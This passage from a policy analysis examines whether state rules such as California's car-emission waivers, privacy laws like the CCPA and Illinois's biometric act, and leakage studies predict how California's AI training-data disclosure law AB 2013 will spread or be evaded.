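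Two courts have since disagreed about much the same question. Fuel producers challenged the restored waiver, and to bring the case they had to show that striking it down would help them sell more fuel. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected their claim in 2024 because nothing in the record showed that carmakers would change their plans for the model years at issue. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2025, finding that the producers would likely recover at least some of their losses. Neither court measured the effect. The Supreme Court had to find only that some effect was likely, so it did not need to estimate how many electric cars the rule added.

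Case histories like these can establish an order of events, such as California's two-year lead on diagnostics, and sometimes a mechanism, as with the 1996 agreements, in which makers accepted a national obligation in writing. A single case can also disprove a sweeping claim. Makers sold separate California cars, so a very large market does not always lead firms to sell one version. But the histories cannot show how much cleaner California made the country's cars, because nobody can observe the United States without the waiver, and federal law, fuel prices and foreign regulation were changing at the same time. The cases also inspired the theory, so their good fit with it is not independent support. Finally, the spread of a standard is not the same as a fall in pollution, because under a national fleet average, cleaner cars in strict states can let makers sell dirtier ones elsewhere, an effect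 economists have estimated.

### The votes against the waivers

In 2025 opponents of the waivers turned to a faster route, the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Act lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule by a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a later law allows it. EPA had always treated waivers as decisions on individual requests, to which the Act does not apply. In February 2025 the agency announced that three of the waivers were rules and sent them to Congress.

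The three waivers covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-powered cars by 2035, its sales quotas for zero-emission trucks, and its limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on the Congressional Review Act, and the Senate's parliamentarian both concluded that the Act did not cover waivers. The Senate's leaders got around this with a procedural vote, both chambers passed the resolutions, and President Trump signed them on 12 June 2025.

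Carmakers behaved very differently this time. Toyota, General Motors and others had lobbied for relief from the state's rules (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, Reuters). The truck makers Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo Group sued after the resolutions. According to the opinion in *Daimler Truck North America LLC*, their claim rests on the federal ban on state standards that lack a waiver.

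California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. They argue, among other claims, that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and states' rights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *California v. United States* sets out the opposing view that courts cannot hear claims that Congress broke the Review Act when passing a law. In July 2026 an appeals court found that three trade groups representing carmakers or dealers, which had applied to join the case on the federal government's side, were entitled to do so, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

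In June 2026 EPA also sent Congress four older waivers, including the 2009 greenhouse-gas waiver and the 2013 waiver it had restored in 2022. In July it sent two more, on ships and harbor craft. California sued over the first four. On 2 September Howell issued a preliminary injunction, noting that each of the four decisions contained a statement that it was not a rule. She ordered EPA to take all steps within its control to restore the situation that existed before June.

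The administration appealed on 15 September (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). By early November, senior Republican senators had asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, but the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The lawsuit over the 2025 votes was still pending. So in late 2026, California had lost its three newest and most ambitious vehicle programs, at least temporarily, while a preliminary order protected the older waivers.

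### Authority that Washington can withdraw

A sceptic could conclude that the California effect in cars depended on federal permission all along. Congress gave the state an exception and let other states copy its standards, and once Congress and the president turned against the arrangement, the newest standards were blocked within months. The carmakers' behavior supports this reading. In 1967 they asked for one national standard. In 2009 they accepted a federal offer of one that California would also accept. In 2025, when the federal government offered to remove California's rules instead, several of them lobbied for that. They seem to have cared more about having a single standard than about keeping it strict, and the 2019 signatories are only a partial exception.

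California needed a waiver only because Congress had already banned state standards for new cars. A state law in a field that Congress has left open needs no such permission. AB 2013 took effect without federal approval, so Congress has no agency decision to cancel by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act. Congress could still preempt the law, but a bill to do so would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Withdrawing a waiver also does little to reverse the spread of technology already in use. Cars across the country have converters and diagnostic computers, which federal standards have long required.

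I find the reply mostly convincing on how secure the authority is, but it leaves out how much federal law helped California.

Section 177 required states that wanted stricter standards to adopt California's, but a state that likes AB 2013 can write a different version. CARB also certifies cars before makers can sell them in the state, and AB 2013 has no comparable regulator. If Congress preempted the law, the summaries already online would stay public, much as the converters stayed in the cars, but California could no longer require summaries for developers' next models.

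## Case histories: privacy laws

States have not needed federal permission for their privacy laws, as California did for its car standards, because Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Privacy laws are also more like AB 2013 than the car standards are, since many of them require companies to publish information and some may cover the data that AI developers train on.

### Hesse and the German federal act

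The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, and the federal government followed with a national act in 1977, according to IAPP's *Privacy Law and History* (2013). Hesse's law covered computer records held by the state's public authorities and created an independent commissioner to supervise them. The federal act also covered private companies.

Market pressure cannot explain this sequence, because Hesse's law required nothing of companies that sold there. At most, Hesse set an example by giving other legislators an existing law and a supervisory office to study. That influence is hard to measure, because West Germany might have passed its own law without Hesse's example. Governments across Europe were computerizing their records at the time, and Sweden passed a national law in 1973.

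### California's two laws of 2003

A California law that took effect in July 2003 requires businesses to tell Californians when someone has obtained their unencrypted personal data, such as Social Security numbers. The law gives no rights to people elsewhere. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a data broker that had sold records to identity thieves, first wrote to about 35,000 Californians. After officials in other states demanded the same for their residents, the company notified roughly 110,000 more people.

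ChoicePoint knew where people lived, so it could have kept treating Californians separately at almost no cost. It stopped because the rest of the country had learned from the letters to Californians that victims in other states were not being notified. State legislatures then copied California's law, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. Economists have tried to measure whether the letters reduced identity theft.

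California's Online Privacy Protection Act, also passed in 2003, spread with much less copying by other states. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy listing the categories of information they collect and the kinds of companies they share it with. Websites could not easily tell where a visitor lived, and a policy costs little to write, so most posted one for all visitors. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, notes that most American websites have a policy although no federal law requires all of them to. He credits state laws such as California's, along with outside services that require sites to have a policy before using their tools.

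California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 is probably the closest precedent for AB 2013. Both laws require a company to describe its own data practices on its website in general terms, and both rely on California's Unfair Competition Law for enforcement. The 2003 law led companies across the country to post privacy policies, but it did not limit what they could collect, so a site that collected nearly everything could comply by saying so.

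The policies do have one legal use, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its published promises. Such conduct was part of the case Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019. This gives companies a reason to be truthful, but also to promise as little as possible.

### Who received California's privacy rights

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) began as a citizens' ballot proposal. Its sponsors withdrew it in 2018 when legislators agreed to pass a slightly weaker version, which took effect in January 2020. Californians can ask a company what it has collected about them, have the data deleted and stop the company from selling it. Voters strengthened the act in November 2020 and created an agency to enforce it.

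Microsoft promised in 2019 to extend the act's core rights to all its American customers, which set it apart from many of its peers, as GeekWire reported. The promise required fairly little change. Microsoft said that many customers would find the controls it already offered under European law stronger than California's. The company also depended less on collecting data than Google did, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Microsoft later urged Congress and other states to pass stricter laws, as Vogel's theory predicts for a firm that already complies.

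Walmart did the opposite. In July 2023, its website showed Illinois visitors a "Your Privacy Choices" link, but anyone who clicked it and selected Illinois learned that further requests were not available there. The company added that it was advocating a national law.

Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) recorded the Walmart example in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, a study of 1,016 popular websites. They visited the sites twice a month from January to July 2023, through connections that appeared to come from different states, and looked for the link that lets people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data. They began with California, Virginia, Colorado and Illinois and added Utah in February.

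| Where the link appeared | Websites |
|---|---|
| All five states | 453 |
| California and Virginia only | 55 |
| California, Virginia and Colorado only | 25 |
| California, Virginia, Colorado and Utah only | 13 |
| California only | 9 |
| Other combinations | 26 |
| Total | 581 |

78% of the sites that had the link showed it even in Illinois, which had no comparable law. More than half of the 360 for-profit sites with revenue below $25 million also had it, although the act probably did not cover most of them. But some companies extended the link to other states only when they had to. The number of sites showing it in Colorado rose sharply as that state's privacy law took effect in July 2023.

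From the start, other companies had hidden the link from visitors outside California. *Setting the Bar Low* (Van Nortwick and Wilson, 2022) found some of them by comparing what websites showed visitors from California and Massachusetts.

Legislatures followed the act less closely than companies did. Eleven states had passed their own privacy laws by September 2023, and seven more did so in 2024. California prescribes the wording of the opt-out link, while Virginia, Colorado and Utah require only a privacy notice and some way to opt out. Utah's law covers fewer companies because a business must exceed thresholds for both revenue and the number of people whose data it handles. Colorado's law, unlike California's, covers non-profits.

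California's law also affected Congress. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that would have preempted parts of the CCPA. California's governor and privacy regulators objected, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi kept the bill from a floor vote. Tran and colleagues point out that blocking the bill helped Americans outside California only if companies gave them the same rights as Californians anyway.

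### Whether Europe deserves the credit

A sceptic could argue that these companies were really responding to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a month before California passed its act. A multinational that had built tools for Europeans to see and delete their data could offer the same tools to Americans at little extra cost.

That fits Microsoft, by its own account, but not most American websites. Frankenreiter found that 58 of 150 US sites gave European users better terms than Americans in October 2018, and few gave Americans most of the European rights. The wording of the opt-out links also comes from California, which first prescribed "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" and later added "or Share". In Tran and colleagues' sample, 91 sites made that change in 2023. The GDPR requires neither phrase. The objection is stronger for privacy policies,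 because European law already required them before the GDPR.

Frankenreiter's results raise a different problem for the California effect. If websites could easily withhold European rights from Americans, they could also withhold California's rights from people in Illinois. The 78% figure does not rule this out, because Tran and colleagues counted links without testing whether opt-out requests from other states would succeed. As Walmart's site shows, a company can display the link everywhere and still turn people away once they click. The share of companies that gave all Americans the right to opt out must be lower than 78%, though nobody has measured it.

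### What Californians got in practice

Many companies did not fully comply even in California. Tran and colleagues identified 496 websites that the act very likely covered and found the link on 349 of them. Of the other 147, only 43 explained that they did not sell personal data, and 41 did not mention the act or the right to opt out.

Compliance had improved in the act's first year. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020) examined the 500 most popular American sites and found that the number that neither offered an opt-out nor denied selling data fell from 163 in July 2020 to 55 in January 2021. Most of the improvement came from sites that claimed not to sell data, which rose from 116 to 207 over the same months. Some of these companies may have stopped selling data, but others may have decided that what they did was not a "sale", and a visitor to the site could not tell which. The 2020 amendments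 narrowed this loophole by also covering data that companies "share" for advertising.

Opting out can also be difficult. *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024) documents manipulative designs, including some that California's rules expressly forbid. Browsers can send an automatic opt-out signal, but Consumer Reports concluded in *Mixed Signals* that many companies may be ignoring it. Since January 2026, websites have had to confirm that they honor the signal. In *GPC Opt Out*, Grigsby (2026) complains that many do so through banners so confusing that he wonders whether the confusion is deliberate.

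California has at least been able to respond to evasion of the CCPA with more exact rules, because an agency can write them. Under AB 2013, only a court or a new law could clarify "high-level summary."

### Asking AI companies for their training data

The CCPA gives people a right to know what a company has collected about them, and several people have used it to ask AI developers about training data. Drew Breunig, a technology writer, wrote to OpenAI in February 2023. His *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which lasted 101 days. After 53 days, OpenAI replied that it had searched its training data for his "verified personal data" and found nothing, although he had not verified any. He then got ChatGPT to produce his email address. OpenAI answered that the model had apparently guessed it from his name. That is plausible, since the address is made of an initial and a surname,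 but Breunig had no way to check.

OpenAI's reply, a 2023 email from customer support, named Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub as sources. It was more specific than the company's first AB 2013 summary, which identified no datasets, according to Goodwin.

In 2024, researchers from three universities sent requests to seven companies. That August, the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy told California's privacy agency how the companies had replied.

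| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Directed the researcher to order history, the privacy policy and a portal for account data |
| Anthropic | Confirmed receipt and said it might check the researcher's identity |
| Google | Confirmed receipt |
| Inflection AI | Told one researcher to type an export command into its chatbot and referred another to the privacy policy |
| Meta | Asked for evidence, such as screenshots, that its models had produced the person's data |
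| Microsoft | Sent files on product use and searches, without saying whether it had trained on them |
| OpenAI | Sent automatic instructions for exporting chats, deleting an account and correcting data |

Nobody received an answer about training data. Meta's reply was especially unhelpful because a model can learn from personal data without repeating it, and outsiders cannot see what data Meta used, which is why the researcher asked.

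The researchers concluded that all seven companies had failed to comply, but the law was less clear. The CCPA excludes much "publicly available" information, which could cover a large part of what developers scrape from the web. The researchers themselves asked the agency to confirm that the act applies to training data. Jaiyesimi and Wang wrote in *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* that it was "not currently clear" how consumers can use the right with generative AI.

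California settled part of the question that autumn with AB 1008, which amended the CCPA to say that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it. FPF (2024), a privacy think tank, warned in a letter on the bill that companies might have to delete people's data from finished models, which could discourage AI development in California. Deletion could be expensive, but the CCPA applies to companies because they do business in California, so they could not avoid it by moving development elsewhere.

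The right to know under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has not led developers to ask users' permission before training on their chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six developers subject to the law and found that all of them train on users' chats by default and that some offer no way to opt out.

### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans or similar data. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), individuals can sue only over certain data breaches.

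Several companies responded by keeping products or features out of the state:

- Google's Arts & Culture app, which matched selfies to paintings, left out the feature in Illinois and Texas in 2018.
- Sony refused to sell its $2,900 robot dog Aibo there, as Trusted Reviews reported, because a camera in its nose learns to recognize members of a household.
- Google's Nest sold its cameras in Illinois with face recognition turned off. The company was still doing so in 2022, when it replied to a customer posting as Darkeclipse (2022) on its support forum.

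Student News Daily's *Sony’s facial recognition robot dog banned in Illinois* quotes Sony's explanation that the dog's data might count as biometric information under the law. Google's app already asked users for consent and did not keep their selfies. Proskauer (2018), a law firm, thought the app met at least some of the law's basic requirements, but noted the many lawsuits in Illinois over the previous year. Residents therefore lost a feature that may have been legal, because Google preferred not to test its legality in court.

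The right to sue does not fully explain where Google withheld the feature. Hyperallergic's *Why Google’s Art Selfie App Doesn’t Work in Texas and Illinois* points out that only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, yet Google withheld the feature there too. Google apparently offered it in Washington, which also had a biometric law.

Lawsuits also changed what companies did outside Illinois. In February 2021 a judge gave final approval to Facebook's $650 million settlement of a case over a tool that recognized people in users' photos. That November the company announced that it would shut down the system worldwide and delete more than a billion people's face templates. The timing suggests that the Illinois case contributed to the decision, but Facebook was also under pressure from federal regulators and from a whistleblower's disclosures.

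The evidence is clearer for Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photos from the web to build a face-search tool. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed never to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop serving Illinois agencies and police for five years. As with California's 1996 agreements with carmakers, a company signed a national commitment to resolve a dispute under state law. But Clearview could still sell to police in other states. It had also told a court in 2020 that it was ending its private accounts, so the settlement partly made permanent a change that earlier lawsuits had prompted. In 2025, a judge approved a settlement in a separate class action that gave the people in the photos a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million.

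The law has been less effective against companies that only use a dataset someone else has built. IBM created a dataset of faces from Flickr photos, and Illinois residents sued several companies that had obtained it. Inside Privacy reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all won before trial. In the Microsoft and Amazon cases, the court found that the relevant conduct had not happened mainly in Illinois. An AI developer that trains on scraped data in another state could make a similar argument. AB 2013 avoids this difficulty because it is a market-access rule.

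Illinois eventually limited the damages. In 2023 its Supreme Court ruled that a company breaks the law every time it scans someone without consent. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe $17 billion. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 200 days could in principle have claimed $400,000. Under an August 2024 amendment, the same employee can recover only once, usually $1,000. The amendment greatly reduces the risk for employers, but a consumer app that negligently scanned a million Illinois residents could still owe $1 billion.

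Other states did not follow Illinois's lead as they had followed California's on breach notices. Technology companies lobbied heavily against similar laws, and MultiState's *How Facial Recognition Regulation Previews AI Policy Battles* finds that no other state has a law as broad as Illinois's.

### Quebec and the Canadian inquiry into OpenAI

Quebec's Law 25, most of which took effect in September 2023, is Canada's strictest private-sector privacy law. There is little good evidence on whether companies applied its rules across the country. Gowling WLG's *Concern, confusion and lack of clarity remain around Québec's new privacy legislation* reports a June 2023 survey of more than 100 organizations, conducted with an advertising trade group. About 70% operated both in Quebec and elsewhere, but the published results cover their readiness and worries, not whether they applied the law outside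 Quebec. Some respondents described steps to leave Quebec because of the privacy law combined with new French-language requirements. The sample was not random, and about a third of respondents worked in advertising, so these comments are weak evidence of how many companies left.

A joint investigation of OpenAI by Canada's federal privacy commissioner and regulators from Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta offers more direct evidence about a frontier developer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) concludes that the company collected too much personal information to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators also found that OpenAI lacked valid consent.

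During the investigation, OpenAI introduced a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It used the filter in developing the models that now run ChatGPT. People use ChatGPT around the world, so the benefit extends beyond Canada. This fits the theory that a firm will not build a second version when a rule affects the foundations of its system.

OpenAI also promised to explain its training sources in plainer language by August 2026. According to the regulators' report, more than 99% of the information used in the first stage of training came from publicly accessible sources, and the rest came from licensed datasets. AB 2013 would not require OpenAI to disclose that figure. Investigators obtained such details by questioning employees and demanding written answers, which nobody can do under AB 2013 without first bringing a case.

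Provincial law was only partly responsible for these changes. The federal regulator took part throughout, OpenAI disputed most of the findings, and European regulators had been pressing it on similar issues. The provinces reached stricter conclusions than the federal office, which considered the complaint conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI "cannot obtain" the consent their laws require for scraped data. Quebec also left the issue of consent unresolved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. But the regulators announced no order to withdraw ChatGPT, so these findings had not yet forced a change beyond what OpenAI had accepted.

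### Why some rules changed conduct

The Illinois law changed products because it requires a company to obtain consent, not just give notice, or stop collecting the data. A mistake can cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. California's 2003 privacy-policy law allows almost any practice that a company discloses. The CCPA falls between the two because it lets people stop the sale of their data, but each person has to find and use the link to do so.

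Penalties matter as well as wording. Nicolas Vermeys, a Quebec legal scholar, told National Magazine that higher fines were what made foreign companies pay attention to the GDPR. But the Illinois experience suggests that severe penalties also have drawbacks, since companies withheld features from residents and other legislatures were reluctant to copy the law. Breach notification laws spread to every state partly because they required much less of businesses.

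The three gaps that Shen and colleagues identify help explain why the requests for training data failed. The CCPA did not clearly cover the information, no regulator had compelled an answer, and even someone who received an answer could not easily have removed the data from a finished model.

Letting individuals sue under AB 2013 would therefore not be enough to make it work like the Illinois law. An Illinois plaintiff can win by showing that a company scanned her face without written consent, whereas a Californian suing over a training-data summary would have to persuade a court that a page covering all twelve topics was not detailed enough to count as a "high-level summary".

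## Statistical studies of relocation, leakage and spillover

Sony's decision to keep its robot dog out of Illinois and the carmakers' 2019 agreements with California show that some companies respond to local rules, but a few cases cannot show how often companies respond or how much. Economists try to measure these responses by comparing many plants, people or websites that a rule covers with others that it does not.

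### How the comparisons work

Many of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emissions from a group of Californian factories fall from 100 units to 90 after a new rule, while emissions from similar factories in other states rise from 100 to 104. The second group stands in for what the Californian factories would have done without the rule, so the estimated effect is

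(90 − 100) − (104 − 100) = −14 units.

The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule and the rule had no effect on the second group. Relocation violates the second condition. If the 4 extra units came from production that left California, the rule cut Californian emissions by 10 units rather than 14, and national emissions by only 6.

### Factories and jobs under the Clean Air Act

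The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act gave economists an unusually good comparison, because they led to stricter rules in some counties than in others. Each year the EPA decides whether each county meets the national standards for several pollutants. If a county misses one, it is called a nonattainment county, and a company that makes a large investment in a polluting plant there must install state-of-the-art controls. Since 1977 the company has also had to offset any new emissions with cuts from another source in the same county.

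Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, combined these decisions for 3,070 counties and four pollutants with 1.75 million plant records from manufacturing censuses between 1967 and 1987. He could compare strict counties with lenient ones, the same plant before and after its county changed status, and polluting plants with clean ones in the same county. The last comparison helps separate the effects of regulation from those of a local downturn. Pittsburgh's county, for example, was in nonattainment for all four pollutants when the recession of 1980 to 1982 hit its factories, so a simple comparison with other counties would have attributed the recession's effects to the air rules.

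Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987 nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries, or 3.4% of manufacturing employment, relative to counties that met the standards. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 118,000 to 1.07 million jobs. He also estimated relative losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but both of those intervals include zero. The results changed little when he looked only at plants that stayed open, so they are not just due to companies choosing other counties for new plants.

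New plants, however, responded strongly. In *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, Becker and Henderson (2000) estimated that nonattainment status reduced openings in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. In a 1997 working paper, they had estimated a reduction of 40% to 50%, which suggests that the estimate depends on the method. They also found that activity shifted toward small single-plant firms, which regulators supervised less closely, so companies could avoid some of the burden by being small as well as by moving.

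The 590,000 figure measures how many jobs strict counties lost relative to lenient ones, not how many the United States lost. If two counties have 100 jobs each and 10 jobs move from the strict county to the lenient one, they end up with 90 and 110. The gap is 20 jobs, although the strict county lost only 10 and the country lost none. In the extreme case where all the lost work moved to lenient counties, the strict ones would have lost about 295,000 jobs and the country none.

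Greenstone doubted that all of the work had moved to more lenient counties. Counties often changed status, so a company could not be sure of escaping regulation by moving, and a steel or paper mill is very expensive to replace. He could not tell from his data how much of the work went to other counties, moved abroad or disappeared. The lenient counties also had some new rules, so the comparison leaves out any jobs lost because of them.

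Earlier researchers had mostly found small or inconsistent effects. Arik Levinson, for instance, reported in 1996 that differences between states' environmental rules did not systematically affect where most manufacturers opened plants. These results may partly reflect how strictness was measured, since a single score for a whole state hides large differences between its counties and industries. Strict rules may also be more common where there is already a lot of industry to regulate, which would make them seem to deter fewer plants than they do.

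But both sets of results could be right. A company can leave a nonattainment county by building 30 miles away and keep its suppliers and much of its workforce. Leaving a state usually costs more. If this explains the difference, the county studies probably overstate how readily firms would leave a state over a rule of similar cost.

### State car limits inside a federal average

Leakage can also occur without any factory moving. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) examines how this could happen with California's greenhouse-gas limits for cars. Thirteen other states had pledged to adopt the limits, while a federal fuel-economy standard applied to each carmaker's nationwide average.

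Suppose a maker sells 100 cars, 40 of them in the strict states, and the federal standard allows average emissions of 250 grams per mile. At first its cars average 250 grams everywhere. The strict states then require 200 grams. The federal total for the fleet is still 100 × 250 = 25,000 grams, and the 40 cleaner cars now use only 8,000 of it. The other 60 cars can therefore average

(25,000 − 8,000) ÷ 60 = 283 grams,

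and the maker still meets the federal standard. If it uses all of that room, the strict states' rule does nothing for national emissions per mile.

A maker may not find it profitable to go that far. If its other cars rise only to 275 grams, emissions fall by 40 × 50 = 2,000 grams in the strict states and rise by 60 × 25 = 1,500 grams elsewhere, so leakage is 75%. The 2009 working-paper version of the study similarly found that leakage would offset 70% to 80% of the reduction from new cars in the adopting states. The study also included used cars, because drivers keep old cars longer when new ones become more expensive. *Competing firms, competing regulators* (2026), a paper on fragmented climate policy, still cites the study as having found severe leakage.

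These figures come from a simulation of how carmakers and buyers would behave, not from sales after the rule. The 2009 national deal largely replaced the simulated arrangement, so nobody could check the prediction against several years of separate state limits.

The problem also depends on the federal rule's design. Goulder and Robert Stavins explain that the problem usually disappears if the federal government prices emissions or does not let makers average across states. With a fixed price on each ton, a cut in California does not make it cheaper to emit in Texas.

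### Industrial emissions after cap-and-trade

In 2013 California began requiring large industrial plants and power stations to hold an allowance for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit. The state auctions some allowances and gives others away, and companies can trade them. A company with factories in several states could avoid part of the cost by producing more outside California.

Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real effects of climate policy*, found that only companies with limited access to finance did this. Their 2021 working paper covers 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. They classed a company as financially constrained if it met most of six common indicators, which included its size, dividends and credit rating. They used data from 2003 to 2008 for this classification to make sure that the new rule had not caused the constraints.

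Constrained companies cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants in other states. Emissions at their plants elsewhere rose 29% more than at plants owned by companies with no Californian presence. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21%. Unconstrained companies did not measurably change their emissions in either place.

Only the poorer companies moved production. The researchers' explanation is that a company that can borrow cheaply already runs every profitable plant, and the Californian plants were still profitable after the rule. A company short of capital has to choose between plants, so a new cost in one state can change which plant it favors. Constrained companies also had more idle capacity elsewhere, so they could shift production without building anything. At $12 a ton, the rule cost them about $20 million each, or 9% of an average constrained company's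 tax bill.

The 29% figure is more trustworthy than the 33% because its comparison group had no Californian production to move. The 33% figure compares Californian plants with plants in other states, some of which were taking over Californian production. The 29% may still be slightly too low if companies outside California won customers from those inside it, since that would raise emissions in the comparison group.

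Only 70 of the 511 companies in the sample had plants both in California and elsewhere, and roughly half of those were constrained, so the main result depends on the behavior of perhaps 35 companies over three years. It provides little evidence about small private firms or the effects of higher allowance prices.

These companies moved production even though California was subsidizing production in the state by giving many industrial plants free allowances based on how much they produce. The free allowances equaled 62% of industrial emissions in 2023, according to IEMAC's *2025 Annual Report of the Independent Emissions Market Advisory Committee* (2026), the official review of the program. Without these allowances, leakage would probably have been greater.

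### Electricity and relabeled imports

California treats electricity differently from cement or steel. Companies that import power into the state must hold allowances for the emissions from producing it, so the rule covers electricity that a Nevada power station sells to Californians. It is one of the few market-access rules in this field that economists have studied closely.

Sellers can still avoid much of the rule's effect through what economists call resource shuffling. Suppose a company outside California owns a hydroelectric dam and a coal plant of equal size, and has been selling the coal power to California and the hydro power to Utah. After the rule, it swaps the contracts. California's recorded emissions fall, but both plants run exactly as before.

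*Leakage Chapter Outline* (Fowlie and Burtraw, 2022), a draft review for the same state committee, explains why this is hard to measure. The western states share one electricity market, so California's rule affects power plants throughout the region and none of them can serve as a clean comparison group. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu dealt with this by matching western plants with similar ones elsewhere in the country. They found that, relative to the matched plants, output had fallen at Californian gas plants and risen at plants in neighboring states.

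The gas plants cut back during the day, while coal plants in other states ran more in the evening. Electricity was hard to store, so the evening coal power could not have replaced the daytime gas, although the pattern looks like leakage. New solar panels explain part of the daytime drop, and the closure of California's San Onofre nuclear plant in 2012 also complicates the comparison. The published version, *California's Cap-and-Trade Program and Emission Leakage in the Western Interconnection* (2024), reports significant potential for leakage but only "some resource shuffling" in the data.

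*Asset Reallocation under Cap-and-Trade* (2025) studies how power plant ownership changed when cap-and-trade programs began in California and the northeastern states. It finds that producers with high carbon costs sold fossil-fuel plants and bought renewable ones in the regulated states, and also changed what they owned in unregulated states. Sold plants can keep running under new owners, so a cleaner portfolio for the seller does not necessarily mean less pollution.

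### Star scientists and state taxes

AI developers depend more on skilled people than on industrial plants, so the best evidence on their mobility may come from studies of how taxes affect where skilled people live. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) followed the American scientists in the top 5% by number of patents from the late 1970s to 2010. Patents record where an inventor lives, so they could count moves between each pair of states and compare them with changes in the states' taxes.

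Moretti and Wilson (2017) found that a 1% rise in after-tax income in one state relative to another increased the flow of star scientists toward it by about 1.8% in the long run. If 100 had been moving there each year, about 102 would move after the change. This is a large response to taxes, but it is a percentage of the scientists who move, who are far fewer than those who stay.

Migration changed after the tax changes rather than before them, and corporate taxes affected scientists who worked for companies but not those in universities or government. Both patterns suggest that the tax changes caused the migration. But a state that cuts taxes may also become friendlier to business in other ways at the same time, and the study cannot fully separate these effects. As with the factory jobs, those gained by one state are lost by another, so the estimates do not show that the country had fewer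 scientists.

### Apps and websites under the GDPR

Europe's privacy law is a market-access rule, since it covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how apps attract users, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

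The timing of the drop fits the law, but there is no good comparison group, because most apps in the store were available to Europeans. Anything else that changed in the app business in 2018 could account for some of the drop. The estimated loss to consumers is even less certain, since it depends on guessing how popular apps that nobody built would have been. The figures are also counts of apps rather than companies, and an abandoned game counts as much as a messaging service with a million users.

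In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found a spillover in the other direction. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after, and counted how often each page, when opened, contacted outside companies such as advertising networks and analytics services. These contacts fell substantially, including on websites that the GDPR did not cover.

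This result can be reconciled with Frankenreiter's finding that many American websites gave Europeans better terms, because he compared written privacy policies, and a company can easily add a paragraph for Europeans. Removing a tracking tool from one region's version of a page takes more work, and the company that supplies the tool may have changed it for all its customers. The two results fit the theory that a rule spreads further when it affects a part of the product that is hard to offer in separate versions. Some website owners may also have wrongly believed that the law applied to them.

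The change may not have lasted. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology companies more than 27,000 leading websites used. For European visitors, the number per site fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect. The overall drop had vanished by the end of 2018, although a drop persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Peukert and colleagues stopped counting at about the same time, so their data cannot show whether the spillover outside Europe lasted.

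### Which results apply to a disclosure duty

These estimates differ in how much they reveal about AB 2013, because the rules behind them offer different ways out.

| Evidence | What triggers the rule | Main way to avoid it | Would that work against AB 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act counties | Running a plant in the county | Produce elsewhere | No |
| Cap-and-trade for industry | Emitting in California | Produce elsewhere | No |
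| Star scientists | Living or working in the state | Move | No |
| State limits on cars | Selling cars in the state | Sell dirtier cars in other states | No |
| Cap-and-trade for imported power | Selling power in the state | Send California the cleaner power | Partly |
| GDPR | Serving people in the EU | Leave the market | Yes |

The first three rows concern location-based rules, so they do not apply to AB 2013, which is a market-access rule. The estimate for cars does not apply either, even though the state limits were also a market-access rule. That estimate depends on a federal average that lets a firm do less in one place after doing more in another, and no federal law sets an average level of disclosure.

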